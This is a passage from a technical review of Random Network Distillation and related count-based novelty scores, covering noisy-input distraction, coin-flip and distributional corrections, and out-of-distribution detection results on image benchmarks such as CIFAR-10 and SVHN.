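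Exact counting would not have helped, because every frame of noise is new and has a prior count of zero. RND's high score for noise is therefore correct as a measure of how often the exact image has occurred, but it is a poor guide to where the agent can learn something useful. Le and colleagues also tried a bonus based on counts of copying errors, using hashing to group similar errors together. They suggest that it did poorly because it was always high on white noise.

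The same thing can happen when only part of the image is random. *Never Give Up* (2020) uses a maze in which every piece of wall takes one of five random colors at each step. Twenty pieces of wall can form 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, color patterns, so the agent almost never sees the same image twice. The RND agent did not explore the maze. An agent with features trained to represent what it could control did explore it, but the same agent with a random projection in place of those features did not. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) also used controllable features in a version of this maze, and the states its method stored eventually covered the maze evenly.

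Random observations with only a few numbers should be easier for the predictor to learn, but they can still distract an agent. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) used a simulated car whose state is a position and a velocity, and added an action that froze the car and returned random numbers as the observation.

| Method | States covered without noise | States covered with noise | Relative drop |
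|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (the paper's method) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error in controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

RND lost a smaller share of its coverage than the method that predicts the next observation in controllable features, which fits the idea that a fixed target helps. But RND covered little to begin with, and its results varied a lot over only five seeds. Attraction to noise may not explain all of each drop, because even an agent that chose actions at random would often freeze the car.

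*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a random coordinate to one room of a four-room maze. The RND agent spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent that steers toward a specified goal, and it continued to do so after finding the goal. If the random coordinate is divided into 11 intervals, the noisy room contains 275 of the maze's 371 cells. A bonus that measured novelty perfectly but treated all coordinates alike would therefore still send an agent there for a long time.

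### What the noise results mean for uncertainty

Some papers interpret the RND score as epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, for example, describes it as novelty that comes from a fixed random prior. This interpretation is correct in a narrow sense for frames of static, because the predictor cannot match the target's output for the next frame and could do so after training on that frame. But this uncertainty is about a random function, and removing it gives the agent no information about its task.

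A high score therefore does not mean that collecting more data will help. A researcher can check by training one predictor on half of the familiar recordings and another on all of them, then comparing their scores on held-out recordings. If doubling the data barely lowers the score, and the predictor closely matches the target's outputs on its training data, the remaining score probably reflects variation that never repeats. Grain in a dark camera image or a screen playing in the background could have this effect.

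Such variation can make a monitor miss unfamiliar inputs as well as raise false alarms. Suppose ordinary noisy images still score 50% of what they did before training. A threshold that accepts most of them has to be above 50%, so the monitor would miss a new object whose image scores 45%. Features that leave out the noise could allow a lower threshold.

### Seen states and unseen kinds of input

A method can count visits to familiar states correctly and still fail to detect a new kind of input. For example, a linear version of the coin-flip network starts with zero weights and is trained on the input (1, 0) four times, each time with a random label of +1 or −1. Its output on that input is the average of the four labels, and the expected square of that average is 1/4, the inverse of the visit count. As in the earlier two-feature example, the second weight never changes, so the network outputs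 0 for the new input (0, 1), which corresponds to an infinite visit count.

Lobel and colleagues describe the same tendency in their full network. Without the frozen random part, a state very different from the training data tends to get a bonus near 0, when it should be near 1. When they tested a version without the random part or the extra training on rare states, it was still accurate for states with more than five visits but inaccurate for very new ones. A test limited to frequently visited states would have missed this flaw.

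The plots of bonus against 1/√n cannot include a state with zero visits either, because 1/√0 is undefined. The states they do include all come from one small world with a fixed set of objects, so they are all the same kind of image. Accurate counts there do not show what the score would be if the colors changed or a second agent appeared. Outside such worlds, counts soon stop being useful for checking the score. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026), which applies coin-flip counts to a language model's search through reasoning steps, notes that nearly every state in a high-dimensional continuous space may be unique. If so, the true count before a visit is almost always zero, whether the state is a harmless variation or a dangerous novelty.

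Count tests can also understate how well RND detects unfamiliar inputs. A monitor does not need to distinguish five visits from twenty if both are safely familiar. In the zero-label experiment, the bonus nearly vanished for repeated states but stayed high for many new ones, a pattern that could be useful for detection even though it tracks counts poorly. One could test this by training RND in the grid world and then showing it images with a new object or different colors. If these images scored above nearly all the visited cells, RND would be a useful detector there.

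## Corrections that use several targets or second moments

In the tests against visit counts, RND scores varied among equally familiar states and fell too fast with repeated visits. Averaging over several random networks reduces the variation. Several methods control how fast the score falls by giving the predictor random labels, so that its remaining error depends on how many labels it has trained on.

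### Averaging independent pairs

The simplest correction is to train B separate pairs of targets and predictors and average their scores. Ciosek and colleagues compute

max(0, ē(x) + βS(x) − σ_A²),

where ē is the average of the B squared errors, S is their standard deviation, β sets the size of a safety margin, and σ_A² is the variance due to aleatoric noise. With an ordinary frozen target, σ_A² can be zero because the labels contain no noise.

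If three pairs give errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.245. With β = 1 and σ_A² = 0.1, the result is 0.5 + 0.245 − 0.1 = 0.645.

The margin βS protects against an average that happens to be too low. It does little to improve the ranking of inputs, at least in very wide networks, because there the standard deviation of a pair's score is √(2/K) times its mean. With K = 32 heads and β = 1, the margin raises every expected score by about 25%, which changes the threshold but not the order of the inputs.

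Averaging scores over several pairs reduces chance errors, as does adding output heads. In the infinite-width limit, ten pairs with one head each are no better than one pair with ten heads. Separate pairs are more useful when the heads of a finite network make correlated errors. If the squared errors of any two heads in a pair have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of a 512-head score is 45% of its mean, compared with 6% if they are uncorrelated. Averaging ten such pairs lowers this to 14% but requires training ten predictors.

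Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the pairs share. In the earlier two-feature example, the distant input (100, 0) had a score of zero with a linear predictor. It would also score zero with every other random pair of linear networks, because the training data always determine the weight on the first feature. Across a thousand pairs, the average error and standard deviation would both be zero, so the safety margin would be zero too.

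### Coin flips as labels

Lobel and colleagues designed their coin-flip network so that its squared output estimates 1/n, where n is the visit count. Each time the agent visits a state, the method generates a new list of d numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and stores it as a label for that state. The network learns to predict these labels. After n visits, a state has n conflicting labels, and the output with the lowest squared error is their average.

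For one number in the list, let z be the average of the n labels c₁, …, c_n. Then

z² = (c₁ + … + c_n)²/n².

Multiplying out the numerator gives n squares, each equal to 1, and cross products such as c₁c₂, which average to zero because the flips are independent. The expected value of z² is therefore n/n² = 1/n.

The case n = 3 is easy to check by hand. All three flips agree with probability 1/4, and then z² = 1. Otherwise two flips outvote the third, so z is 1/3 or −1/3 and z² = 1/9. The average is

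1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3.

The square root of the mean squared output is then an estimate of the usual exploration bonus, 1/√n.

A single coin gives a poor estimate. After n visits, the variance of z² is 2/n² − 2/n³, so after three visits its standard deviation is 0.385, larger than the 1/3 that z² is meant to estimate. Averaging over d coins divides the variance by d. With d = 20, the number Lobel and colleagues used, the standard deviation after three visits falls to 0.086, or 26% of the mean.

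Any random labels with mean 0 and variance 1 would give the same expected value of 1/n. Lobel and colleagues prove that coin flips give the estimate with the lowest variance. The difference is greatest after one visit, when the square of a coin-flip label is always 1, while the square of a label drawn from a normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.41.

All this assumes that the network can store a separate average for each state. A linear network generally cannot, and Lobel and colleagues derive what it estimates instead. If the rows of a matrix S are the visited states, the estimated inverse count of a state x is x(SᵀS)⁻¹xᵀ. Suppose the agent has visited (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once. The new state (0.5, 0.5) has an estimated inverse count of 0.25/4 + 0.25/1 = 0.3125, which corresponds to 3.2 visits, although the agent has never been there. The estimate also still depends on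 input length, since (10, 0) gets an inverse count of 100/4 = 25.

### The random prior

To keep the output from falling near zero on states unlike the training data, Lobel and colleagues add a frozen random network, the random prior, to the trainable one:

f(x) = f̂(x) + p(x).

Here f̂ is the trainable part and p is the prior, rescaled so that its average squared output over the data is 1. If f̂ is close to zero on a new state, the squared output is about 1, so the estimated visit count is also about 1. f̂ is trained to predict the label minus p(x), so the prior's influence fades where there is enough data.

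The network therefore recognizes a new kind of state because of the random prior, not the coin flips. The trainable part has to learn to cancel a random function, much as an RND predictor learns to copy one. If the trainable part also cancels the prior far from the training data, a new input gets a low score.

Lobel and colleagues also train the network more often on states with high scores or few previous updates. Without the prior, a new state whose score starts near zero also gets a low priority, so the network may not train on it enough to correct the score.

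Agents with the full method outperformed RND agents on six of nine versions of simulated robot-arm tasks, with one tie, and on four of five tasks with a simulated robot hand or a four-legged robot in a maze. The method needs more memory because it stores old states and their labels. Lobel and colleagues reserved 160 GB of memory for it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 16 GB for the other methods.

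### Distributional RND

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* names two faults of the RND bonus. *Initial bonus inconsistency* means that bonuses differ between states before any training. *Final bonus inconsistency* means that bonuses after training do not match how often the states occur in the data.

The proposed remedy, distributional RND, has one predictor and N frozen targets. For a single output head, let g₁(x), …, g_N(x) be the targets' outputs, μ(x) their mean and M₂(x) the mean of their squares. Each time x occurs, the method picks one target at random and uses its output as the predictor's label.

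If the predictor fits x perfectly, its output u(x) after n visits is the average of n labels. The square of this average contains n squared labels, which average M₂, and n(n − 1) cross products, which average μ². The expected value of u² is therefore

M₂/n + (n − 1)μ²/n.

Subtracting μ² leaves (M₂ − μ²)/n, so the expected value of

(u² − μ²)/(M₂ − μ²)

is exactly 1/n. The full score combines the distance from the targets' mean with the square root of this estimate:

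b = α(u − μ)² + (1 − α)√((u² − μ²)/(M₂ − μ²)).

The two parts are the distance term and the count term. The paper uses ten targets and α = 0.9. The distance term is meant to matter most early on, when the count estimate is noisy. As training proceeds, the distance term shrinks to about a hundredth of the count term while α stays fixed.

With one target and α = 1, the method is ordinary RND. If the labels are instead +1 and −1 and α = 0, it becomes the coin-flip network without its random prior.

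The paper compares the bonuses with their ideal distribution on a two-dimensional square, using 100 random data distributions. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal.

| | Ideal bonus | RND | Distributional RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Equal everywhere | 0.0377 | 0.0070 |
| After training | Proportional to 1/√n | 0.0946 | 0.0476 |

If the deviations are small, the typical error falls from about 27% to 12% before training and from 43% to 31% after it. An error of 31% is still large for anyone who wants to estimate visit counts. In a separate run after training, the count term alone had a divergence of 0.0396, while the combined score had 0.0524, so adding the distance term made the score a less accurate measure of visits.

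The paper's linear analysis does not explain the improvement before training. Averaging N targets changes the factor of 2 in the earlier linear formula to 1 + 1/N for every input. With ten targets, all expected bonuses fall by 45%, so the proportions that the divergence compares stay the same. The networks' architectures may partly explain the improvement, because the targets in this experiment had two layers and the predictor had three. Averaging removes most of the targets' contribution and leaves the predictor's, which may vary less across the square.

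Another test used 100 categories, with the first occurring once, the second twice and so on. The distributional bonus followed the number of occurrences more closely than the RND bonus did. But the inputs were lists with a single 1 and 99 zeros, so each category had its own weights in the first layer. Camera images overlap much more, which makes separate counts harder to learn.

### An estimate that can be negative

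Suppose there are two targets, and on some input they return 1 and 3. Then μ = 2, M₂ = (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and M₂ − μ² = 1. After one visit, a perfectly fitted predictor returns 1 or 3 with equal probability. The estimate of 1/n is

(1 − 4)/1 = −3 or (9 − 4)/1 = 5.

The two estimates average to 1, the correct value for one visit, but neither is close to 1. Half the time the estimate is negative, so it has no real square root to use in the count term.

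The reason becomes clear when the numerator is split into two parts:

u² − μ² = (u − μ)² + 2μ(u − μ).

The squared distance is never negative and has the right average. The product 2μ(u − μ) averages zero, but it can have either sign and shrinks only as 1/√n. In the example, its standard deviation after 100 visits is 0.4, while the quantity being estimated, 1/n, is 0.01. Unless μ is zero, the error grows relative to 1/n as the number of visits increases, although the paper describes the count term as more reliable at high counts because its variance approaches zero.

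ObjectRL (2025), an open-source library that reimplements the method of Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), avoids negative estimates by taking the absolute value of the numerator. It then limits the ratio to between 0.001 and 1 and takes the square root. According to a comment in the library, these limits are an undocumented feature of the original code, which Yang, Tao and colleagues have released. The library's tutorial *Example 1* keeps the absolute value but leaves out the limits.

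With both steps, −3 and 5 each become 1, which happens to be the correct value after one visit. After 100 visits, however, the count term in this example averages about 0.5 when it should be 0.1. The absolute value makes the negative errors positive, so they can no longer cancel the positive ones. When these errors dominate, the count term falls only as n^(−1/4) instead of the intended 1/√n. The problem is smaller when μ is small compared with the spread of the targets, and it disappears for coin flips because their mean is exactly zero.

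### What the derivation assumes about training

The derivation assumes that the predictor fits each input separately, but in a real network, inputs share weights. If an input that occurred once is similar to others that occurred thousands of times, the predictor's output on it will be close to μ and it will look familiar. This is useful if the inputs really are alike, but it hides a dangerous difference if that difference barely changes the network's output. The derivation also doesn't determine the score for an input that never occurred, because there are no labels to average.

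The formula also assumes one label per visit. ObjectRL picks a new random target at every training update and uses it for the whole batch. If the agent visits a state once but the predictor trains on it 100 times, the state gets 100 labels, so the score reflects the amount of training as well as the number of visits. Lobel and colleagues avoid this by storing each label with its state.

Gradient descent also gives recent labels more weight than old ones. If each update moves the output a tenth of the way toward a newly drawn label, the expected squared distance from μ levels off at 1/19 of the targets' variance, so a state visited a thousand times would look as if it had been visited only 19 times.

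### Results with agents

The paper tested distributional RND mainly by measuring whether it helped agents earn more reward. In offline learning, distributional RND had higher average scores than RND on all three groups of datasets. The last column shows ReBRAC, which keeps the agent close to the recorded actions without using a novelty score.

| Type of task | RND | Distributional RND | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
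| Simulated walking and hopping robots (18 datasets) | 82.6 | 86.0 | 81.2 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (6 datasets) | 60.9 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| Robot hand (12 datasets) | 12.9 | 23.5 | 58.6 |

The improvement in the maze is large, but on the robot-hand datasets, imitating the recordings scored 36.7, well above both methods based on random networks. The gain on the walking and hopping robots is smaller than the gain from Jeong and colleagues' cosine target, which reached 87.8 with a single target.

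In tests that varied α on three of the locomotion datasets, the count term alone averaged only 39.8, although it had been closest to the ideal visit-count bonus. The distance term alone averaged 84.0, the combination with α = 0.9 averaged 87.2, and ordinary RND averaged 83.0. The limits in the code may partly explain the count term's low score. Wherever the estimate exceeds 1, the term stays at 1, so a small change to an action does not change the penalty, and the agent gets no information about how to adjust the action.

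Using ten targets instead of one improved the average from 83.4 to 87.0, but it stayed at 87.0 with twenty. The extra targets added little computation because they need no training.

In online exploration, distributional RND had the highest final scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* and two other Atari games. It also did well with simulated robot hands and arms, except on a pen-turning task, where it showed little advantage. The comparison with the coin-flip network is less informative because the paper used only that method's core formula and left out the extra training on rare states, which Lobel and colleagues had found to improve accuracy.

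### Random Distribution Distillation

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* replaces the group of targets with one target network, whose output μ(x) is the mean of the labels. Each label is μ(x) plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The score is (u − μ)², averaged over the output heads. If the predictor fits each input separately, the score's expected value is the σ²/n given earlier.

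Using only the squared distance prevents negative estimates. With labels of 1 and 3, for example, (u − μ)² is 1 after one visit whichever label comes up. This change also removes the product 2μ(u − μ), which caused most of the noise at high counts. With 64 heads whose noise is independent, the estimate's standard deviation is about 18% of its mean.

The method uses this squared distance as the bonus, without taking its square root, so the ideal bonus falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. After 100 visits, it is 1% of its one-visit value, compared with 10% for the standard count bonus.

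The paper also shows that the score is at most the sum of σ²/n and the squared difference between the actual predictor and the best one. The proof treats the predictor as fixed while averaging over the labels, even though the predictor was trained on those labels. If the predictor and the labels depend on each other, the sum may have to be doubled to remain a valid bound.

The theory also assumes that the label distributions of different states are independent. The paper acknowledges that this may fail because a neural network produces the means, and similar states are likely to have similar ones. That would make one state's labels easier to predict from another's. In the paper's small numerical examples, the mean is 1 at every point. A predictor could match such a target everywhere by learning a single constant, and every unfamiliar input would then get a score near zero.

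The new estimate did count visits more accurately in those examples. RND gave very different bonuses to five states with the same number of visits. The new estimate also stayed closer to 1/n than distributional RND's count estimate did.

The main tests again measured reward. Agents with Random Distribution Distillation had the best or tied-for-best average on 11 of 12 games and robot tasks. On *Montezuma's Revenge* they averaged 8,238.5 points, compared with 6,828.5 for distributional RND and 5,494.3 for RND. Distributional RND did better on *Gravitar*, another Atari game, with 3,875.2 points to Random Distribution Distillation's 3,342.1.

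It is hard to say how much of the advantage is due to the method. Burda and colleagues had already reached 8,152 on *Montezuma's Revenge* with ordinary RND in their own setup. The comparison also lists a standard error of 0.0 for both RND and distributional RND on that game. Training runs with different random seeds normally vary, so these figures are not useful estimates of the uncertainty.

### Counting lines of reasoning

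Coin-flip counts have also found a use in language models. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* applies them to Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible reasoning steps. The search prefers branches with a high estimated value but adds a bonus for those with few visits. In simplified form, it chooses the branch with the highest

Q + c√(log N/n),

where Q is the estimated value, N is the number of visits to the parent, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c sets the weight of exploration.

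Ordinary visit counts treat two wordings of the same idea as separate branches. In one example from the paper, the search had explored a substitution argument eight times. It then found the same argument in different words and a new approach based on a product identity. Each new branch had one visit, so both received the same large bonus. Coin-flip counts gave similar values to the two versions of the substitution argument and a different value to the new approach.

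To get these counts, the method adds one linear layer that takes as input the language model's internal representation of each token (a short piece of text). The layer learns to predict coin-flip labels and produces an inverse count for each token. Within a reasoning step, the method keeps a set percentage of the tokens, choosing those with the highest inverse counts. It then drops short isolated runs and averages the inverse counts of the rest. The reciprocal of this average replaces the visit count in the search formula.

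The paper proves that shared counts can greatly reduce exploration in an idealized problem. It measures regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best action. If every inferior idea has m equivalent wordings, counting each wording separately leads to about m times as much regret in the long run as sharing counts across them. With ten wordings each, ruling out the inferior ideas takes about ten times as much effort. The proof assumes that the equivalent wordings are already identified, but the coin-flip layer has to learn which ones are equivalent.

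Across five mathematics benchmarks, replacing only the counts at inference raised average accuracy by 3.79 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.71 for Qwen3-4B, two open-weight language models. Also using the learned counts in training brought the total gains over standard tree search to 4.96 and 4.37 points. These results are good evidence that the model's representations group similar lines of reasoning, but weaker evidence that the score would recognize an entirely new kind of reasoning, especially since the formula for the linear layer includes no random prior.

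### Better counts do not guarantee better detection

Of these corrections, only averaging over pairs has been tested directly as an OOD detector, in Ciosek and colleagues' image experiments with one and ten pairs. Lobel and colleagues checked the coin-flip network against true visit counts and measured agents' rewards. The evidence for distributional RND and Random Distribution Distillation comes from small synthetic datasets and rewards, and for the language-model version from accuracy on reasoning tasks. The offline experiments come closest to testing detection because the agent has to avoid unfamiliar actions, but a higher reward does not show which unfamiliar actions the score would miss.

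A correction that improves counting can make detection harder. Suppose a robot's camera records 10,000 training images, all different. A coin-flip network that memorizes every label outputs +1 or −1 on each image, so every training image scores 1. A completely new scene also scores about 1 because of the random prior. Both scores are reasonable as counts, but they don't separate the new scene from the familiar ones. An RND predictor that memorizes its targets would score 0 on the same training images.

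The coin-flip network is useful for detection only if it treats similar images as repeat visits. If it averages the labels of 25 nearly identical images, their expected score falls to 1/25 = 0.04, well below that of a new scene. Distributional RND and Random Distribution Distillation also need to average labels across similar images, because a predictor that memorizes one random label per image does not reach the mean μ on familiar data.

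## Tests on image datasets

Image benchmarks test directly whether RND can tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A researcher trains RND on one collection of images, scores images from that collection and a second one, and computes the AUROC. Two early studies used the same two collections and got nearly opposite results.

### Opposite results on house numbers

Both studies took their familiar images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and unfamiliar ones from SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View. Ciosek and colleagues trained on four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and also tested on the withheld classes. On SVHN, RND had an AUROC of 0.95 with one pair of networks and 0.97 with ten pairs.

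Choi and Chung trained RND on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.211 on SVHN, which is too far below 0.5 to be just noise. A random SVHN house number had a 79% chance of getting a lower novelty score than a random CIFAR-10 photograph, so RND separated the two datasets fairly well, but in the wrong direction.

The researchers used much larger networks than Burda and colleagues used in their digit test, where the target had four layers. Here the target was the first 33 layers of ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, with random weights. The predictor had the same layers plus two residual blocks (groups of layers that add a correction to their input). The researchers resized every image to 32 × 32 pixels, trained for 100 passes over the data and averaged the results over two random seeds.

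They also trained on photographs of scenes (LSUN), celebrities' faces (CelebA) and 200 kinds of objects (TinyImageNet). The table gives RND's AUROC for each combination they tested.

| Trained on | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.211 | – | – | 0.941 | 0.923 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.079 | 0.184 | 0.213 | – | – |
| LSUN | 0.190 | 0.430 | 0.467 | – | – |
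| CelebA | 0.410 | 0.743 | 0.741 | – | – |

Eight of the twelve values are below 0.5. The high values in the first row are also less impressive than they look. RND usually gave a TinyImageNet image a higher score than a CIFAR-10 image, whichever dataset it was trained on. It did so 92% of the time after training on CIFAR-10 and 82% of the time after training on TinyImageNet.

The AUROCs from the two directions would average 0.5 if training had no effect on how images rank, and 1 for a perfect detector. They average 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and 0.69 for CIFAR-10 and LSUN. Most of the 0.923 therefore reflects a fixed difference between two collections of photographs, and testing only one direction would not have revealed this. Newer detectors can have a related problem. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces an inflated gain in OOD detection to the identity of the datasets.

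### Why smooth images are easy to predict

Choi and Chung suspected that RND gives low scores to images with little fine detail, so they tested it on blurred photographs. They blurred the photographs using singular value decomposition, which treats each color channel as a 32 × 32 table of numbers. It writes the table as a sum of up to 32 simple patterns, each with a weight called a singular value. The patterns with small weights mostly contain fine detail, so setting the 28 smallest weights to zero blurs the image. This leaves four patterns in each channel, which mostly contain broad shapes.

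RND scored blurred CIFAR-10 test images lower than the originals throughout training. In one comparison, blurring lowered the average score by 8%. Adding random noise reliably raised the average score. Across 20 runs, the increase was at least 3% for noise with 10% of the image's length (as used in the earlier linear formula) and at least 14% for noise with 20%.

A linear example shows how an image that the predictor has never seen can be easier to predict than a new photograph of a familiar kind. Suppose every familiar photograph is the sum of a broad shape c, which all of them share, and fine detail that is unique to each. Let each part have a squared length of 1, and let all the parts be perpendicular to one another. As in the earlier linear model, the expected score is proportional to the squared length of whatever the training images do not cover. After training on 99 photographs, the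 relative scores are as follows:

| Input | Relative score |
|---|---|
| One of the 99 training photographs | 0 |
| A blurred photograph, consisting only of c | 0.01 |
| A house number with new broad shapes (0.3) and little detail (0.2) | 0.5 |
| A new familiar photograph | 1.01 |

The blurred photograph has a score near zero because the training images together determine the predictor's output on it. The new photograph contains detail that no training image shares, so its score stays high no matter how many photographs the predictor trains on. The house number has unfamiliar shapes, but they raise its score less than the fine detail raises the new photograph's score.

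The example is consistent with both of Choi and Chung's experiments, since blurring removes hard-to-predict detail and noise adds it. It may also explain why TinyImageNet scores so high in both directions, because shrinking a larger photograph to 32 × 32 pixels packs more detail into each pixel. The example is simplified, though, because real photographs share some of their detail and a nonlinear network does not measure novelty in raw pixels.

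In this failure, the predictor still makes errors on new photographs, but its errors on simple unfamiliar images are smaller. The overgeneralizing predictor described earlier instead matches the target everywhere.

### Training images or new images

Smoothness can explain Choi and Chung's result, but Ciosek and colleagues used the same house-number images and got an AUROC of 0.95. The results most likely differ because the two studies compared the house numbers with different sets of familiar images. Choi and Chung used CIFAR-10 test images, which the predictor had not trained on. Ciosek and colleagues label their familiar images "Train". If the predictor trained on those images, the AUROC partly measures whether it memorized individual photographs.

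In the linear example, a single detector gives house numbers a score of 0.5, which is higher than the score of every training photograph and lower than that of every new one. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers is therefore 1 against training photographs and 0 against new ones.

The actual figures are also compatible. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for training photographs, 2.3 for house numbers and 3.5 for new CIFAR-10 photographs. The AUROC for house numbers is then 0.95 against the training photographs and about 0.20 against the new ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training photographs would flag about 75% of the house numbers but also about 97% of new CIFAR-10 photographs, so a monitor with these scores would be useless despite the AUROC of 0.95.

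Another of Choi and Chung's experiments suggests the same order of scores. Because house numbers scored too low, an obvious remedy is to flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. To do this, Choi and Chung measured how far each image's score was from the average score of the 50,000 training images. The AUROC rose only from 0.211 to 0.411, so house numbers were closer to that average than new CIFAR-10 photographs were more often than not. If the new photographs had scored about the same as the training images, house numbers should usually have been farther away. The result is what one would expect if the training images scored lower than both groups, although a narrow spread among the house numbers' scores could have the same effect.

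A direct test for memorization is to compute the AUROC of familiar images held out of training against the training images. This AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is 0.95, the detector is distinguishing individual training images from others of the same kind, so comparing unfamiliar images with training images is weak evidence that it detects unfamiliar inputs. Recent papers avoid this problem by comparing unfamiliar images with held-out familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) takes its familiar images from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and *VOLTA* (2026) also uses familiar test images.

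The choice matters even more for withheld classes. A photograph from a withheld CIFAR-10 class has about as much detail as one from a familiar class, so smoothness neither helps nor hurts the detector much. Without memorization, such tests can be very hard. *VOLTA* treated half of TinyImageNet's 200 classes as familiar and half as unfamiliar, and its method had an AUROC of 0.571. Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, had an AUROC of 0.551.

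Ciosek and colleagues also compared RND with dropout, deep ensembles and ensembles with adversarial training (training on slightly altered images chosen to cause errors). If the familiar images were training images, that comparison could favor the method that fits individual images most closely. That may be RND, because its predictor has to match a separate set of target outputs for every image, while a classifier only has to get the class right.

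Other differences between the studies may contribute to the disagreement. House numbers may stand out more against four familiar classes than against ten. The networks also differed, but too small a predictor is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since both papers favor a predictor with more layers than the target. The length of training is hard to compare, but stopping earlier would not have solved Choi and Chung's problem, because their blurred images scored lower at every stage. Scoring training images, new CIFAR-10 images and house numbers with the same trained networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from memorization.

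### Training against blurred copies

Choi and Chung's remedy, SVD-RND, gives the predictor something different to learn on smooth images. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. Make a blurred copy of every training image by setting its K smallest singular values to zero.
2. Create two target networks, g₀ and g₁, with independent random weights, and freeze both.
3. Train one predictor u to match g₀ on the original images and g₁ on the blurred copies.
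4. Score a new image x by the squared difference between u(x) and g₀(x). The second target plays no part in scoring.

Suppose that on a smooth image g₀ returns 0.4 and g₁ returns −0.8. If the predictor treats the image like a blurred copy, it returns about −0.8, and the score is about 1.2² = 1.44. An ordinary RND predictor might have returned 0.5 on the same image, for a score of 0.01. More training does not lower the score of 1.44, because that score comes from the difference between two frozen networks.

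The AUROCs improved for every combination:

| Trained on | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.981 | – | – | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.983 | 0.969 | 0.960 | – | – |
| LSUN | 0.986 | 0.795 | 0.801 | – | – |
| CelebA | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.964 | – | – |

The average over both directions rises from 0.55 to 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and from 0.69 to 0.89 for CIFAR-10 and LSUN. The ranking now depends mostly on which dataset the predictor trained on.

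The predictor also learned more about the content of the photographs with SVD-RND than with ordinary RND. Choi and Chung froze its first 15 layers and trained a linear classifier on their output to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The classifier was right 55.6% of the time with SVD-RND, 42.1% with ordinary RND and 36.6% with an untrained network. When they used the first 27 layers and a larger classifier, it was right 57.2% of the time with ordinary RND and 66.4% with the untrained network. Training a predictor to copy a random network evidently does little to make it learn what a photograph shows.

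For these results, Choi and Chung chose the amount of blur using the first 1,000 images of each unfamiliar test set, which a real monitor would not have. They therefore also tested a rule that uses only familiar images. It measures the detail in an image by its effective rank, which is roughly the number of patterns that contribute substantially. For example, singular values of 8, 4, 2 and 2 make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of their total. The entropy of these shares is 1.75 bits, so the effective rank is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, compared with 4 if all four values were equal.

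The rule makes several blurred copies of each image, each with its own target, and spaces the logarithms of their effective ranks evenly. With four copies, these logarithms are 50%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% of the original's. A detector trained this way on CIFAR-10 had AUROCs of 0.964 on SVHN, 0.987 on LSUN and 0.988 on TinyImageNet, about as good as the tuned version. One trained on TinyImageNet had an AUROC of 0.939 on CIFAR-10 with four copies but only 0.831 with three. The rule removes the need for unfamiliar examples, but someone still has to choose the number of copies.

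The kind of alteration also matters. With TinyImageNet as the familiar collection, blurring with a Gaussian filter gave an AUROC of only 0.497 on CIFAR-10, while blurring with singular values gave 0.969. With CelebA, adding rotated copies to the blurred ones raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.963 to 0.996. This remedy may therefore help little if the designer expects the wrong kind of novelty.

Recent detectors trained on real outliers can be similarly uneven. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that outlier exposure, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset, has an AUROC of 0.999 on TinyImageNet but only 0.767 on CIFAR-10. Its training outliers probably resembled TinyImageNet more than CIFAR-10.

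### Simple grayscale images

RND did much better in a more recent test on simpler images. In *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) used four collections of small grayscale images: handwritten digits (MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST), letters in many typefaces (NotMNIST) and items of clothing (FashionMNIST). They trained on each collection in turn and took the unfamiliar images from the other three and from altered copies of the familiar one. The altered copies had random changes to brightness and contrast, and some patches were set to zero.

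| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.857 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 0.923 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 0.940 |
| RND | 0.944 |
| Contextual similarity distillation | 0.966 |
| The same, with altered training images | 0.982 |

The average covers every pair of collections in both directions, so a score that always ranked the collections in the same order, whatever the predictor trained on, would average 0.5 over the pairs. Even with a perfect result on the altered copies, which make up a quarter of the tests, its overall average would be 0.625. A fixed order therefore cannot explain RND's 0.944, which is strong evidence that RND's score can reflect what the predictor trained on.

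RND may do better here because the images contain less unpredictable detail. In the linear example, if the squared length of each photograph's unique detail were 0.1 instead of 1, a new photograph of a familiar kind would score about 0.10, well below the house number's 0.5.

RND did slightly better than the 15-member ensemble. This result fits the theoretical link between RND and ensembles, but it does not test whether the two match exactly, because the networks had different architectures. Two detectors with the same AUROC can also miss different images.

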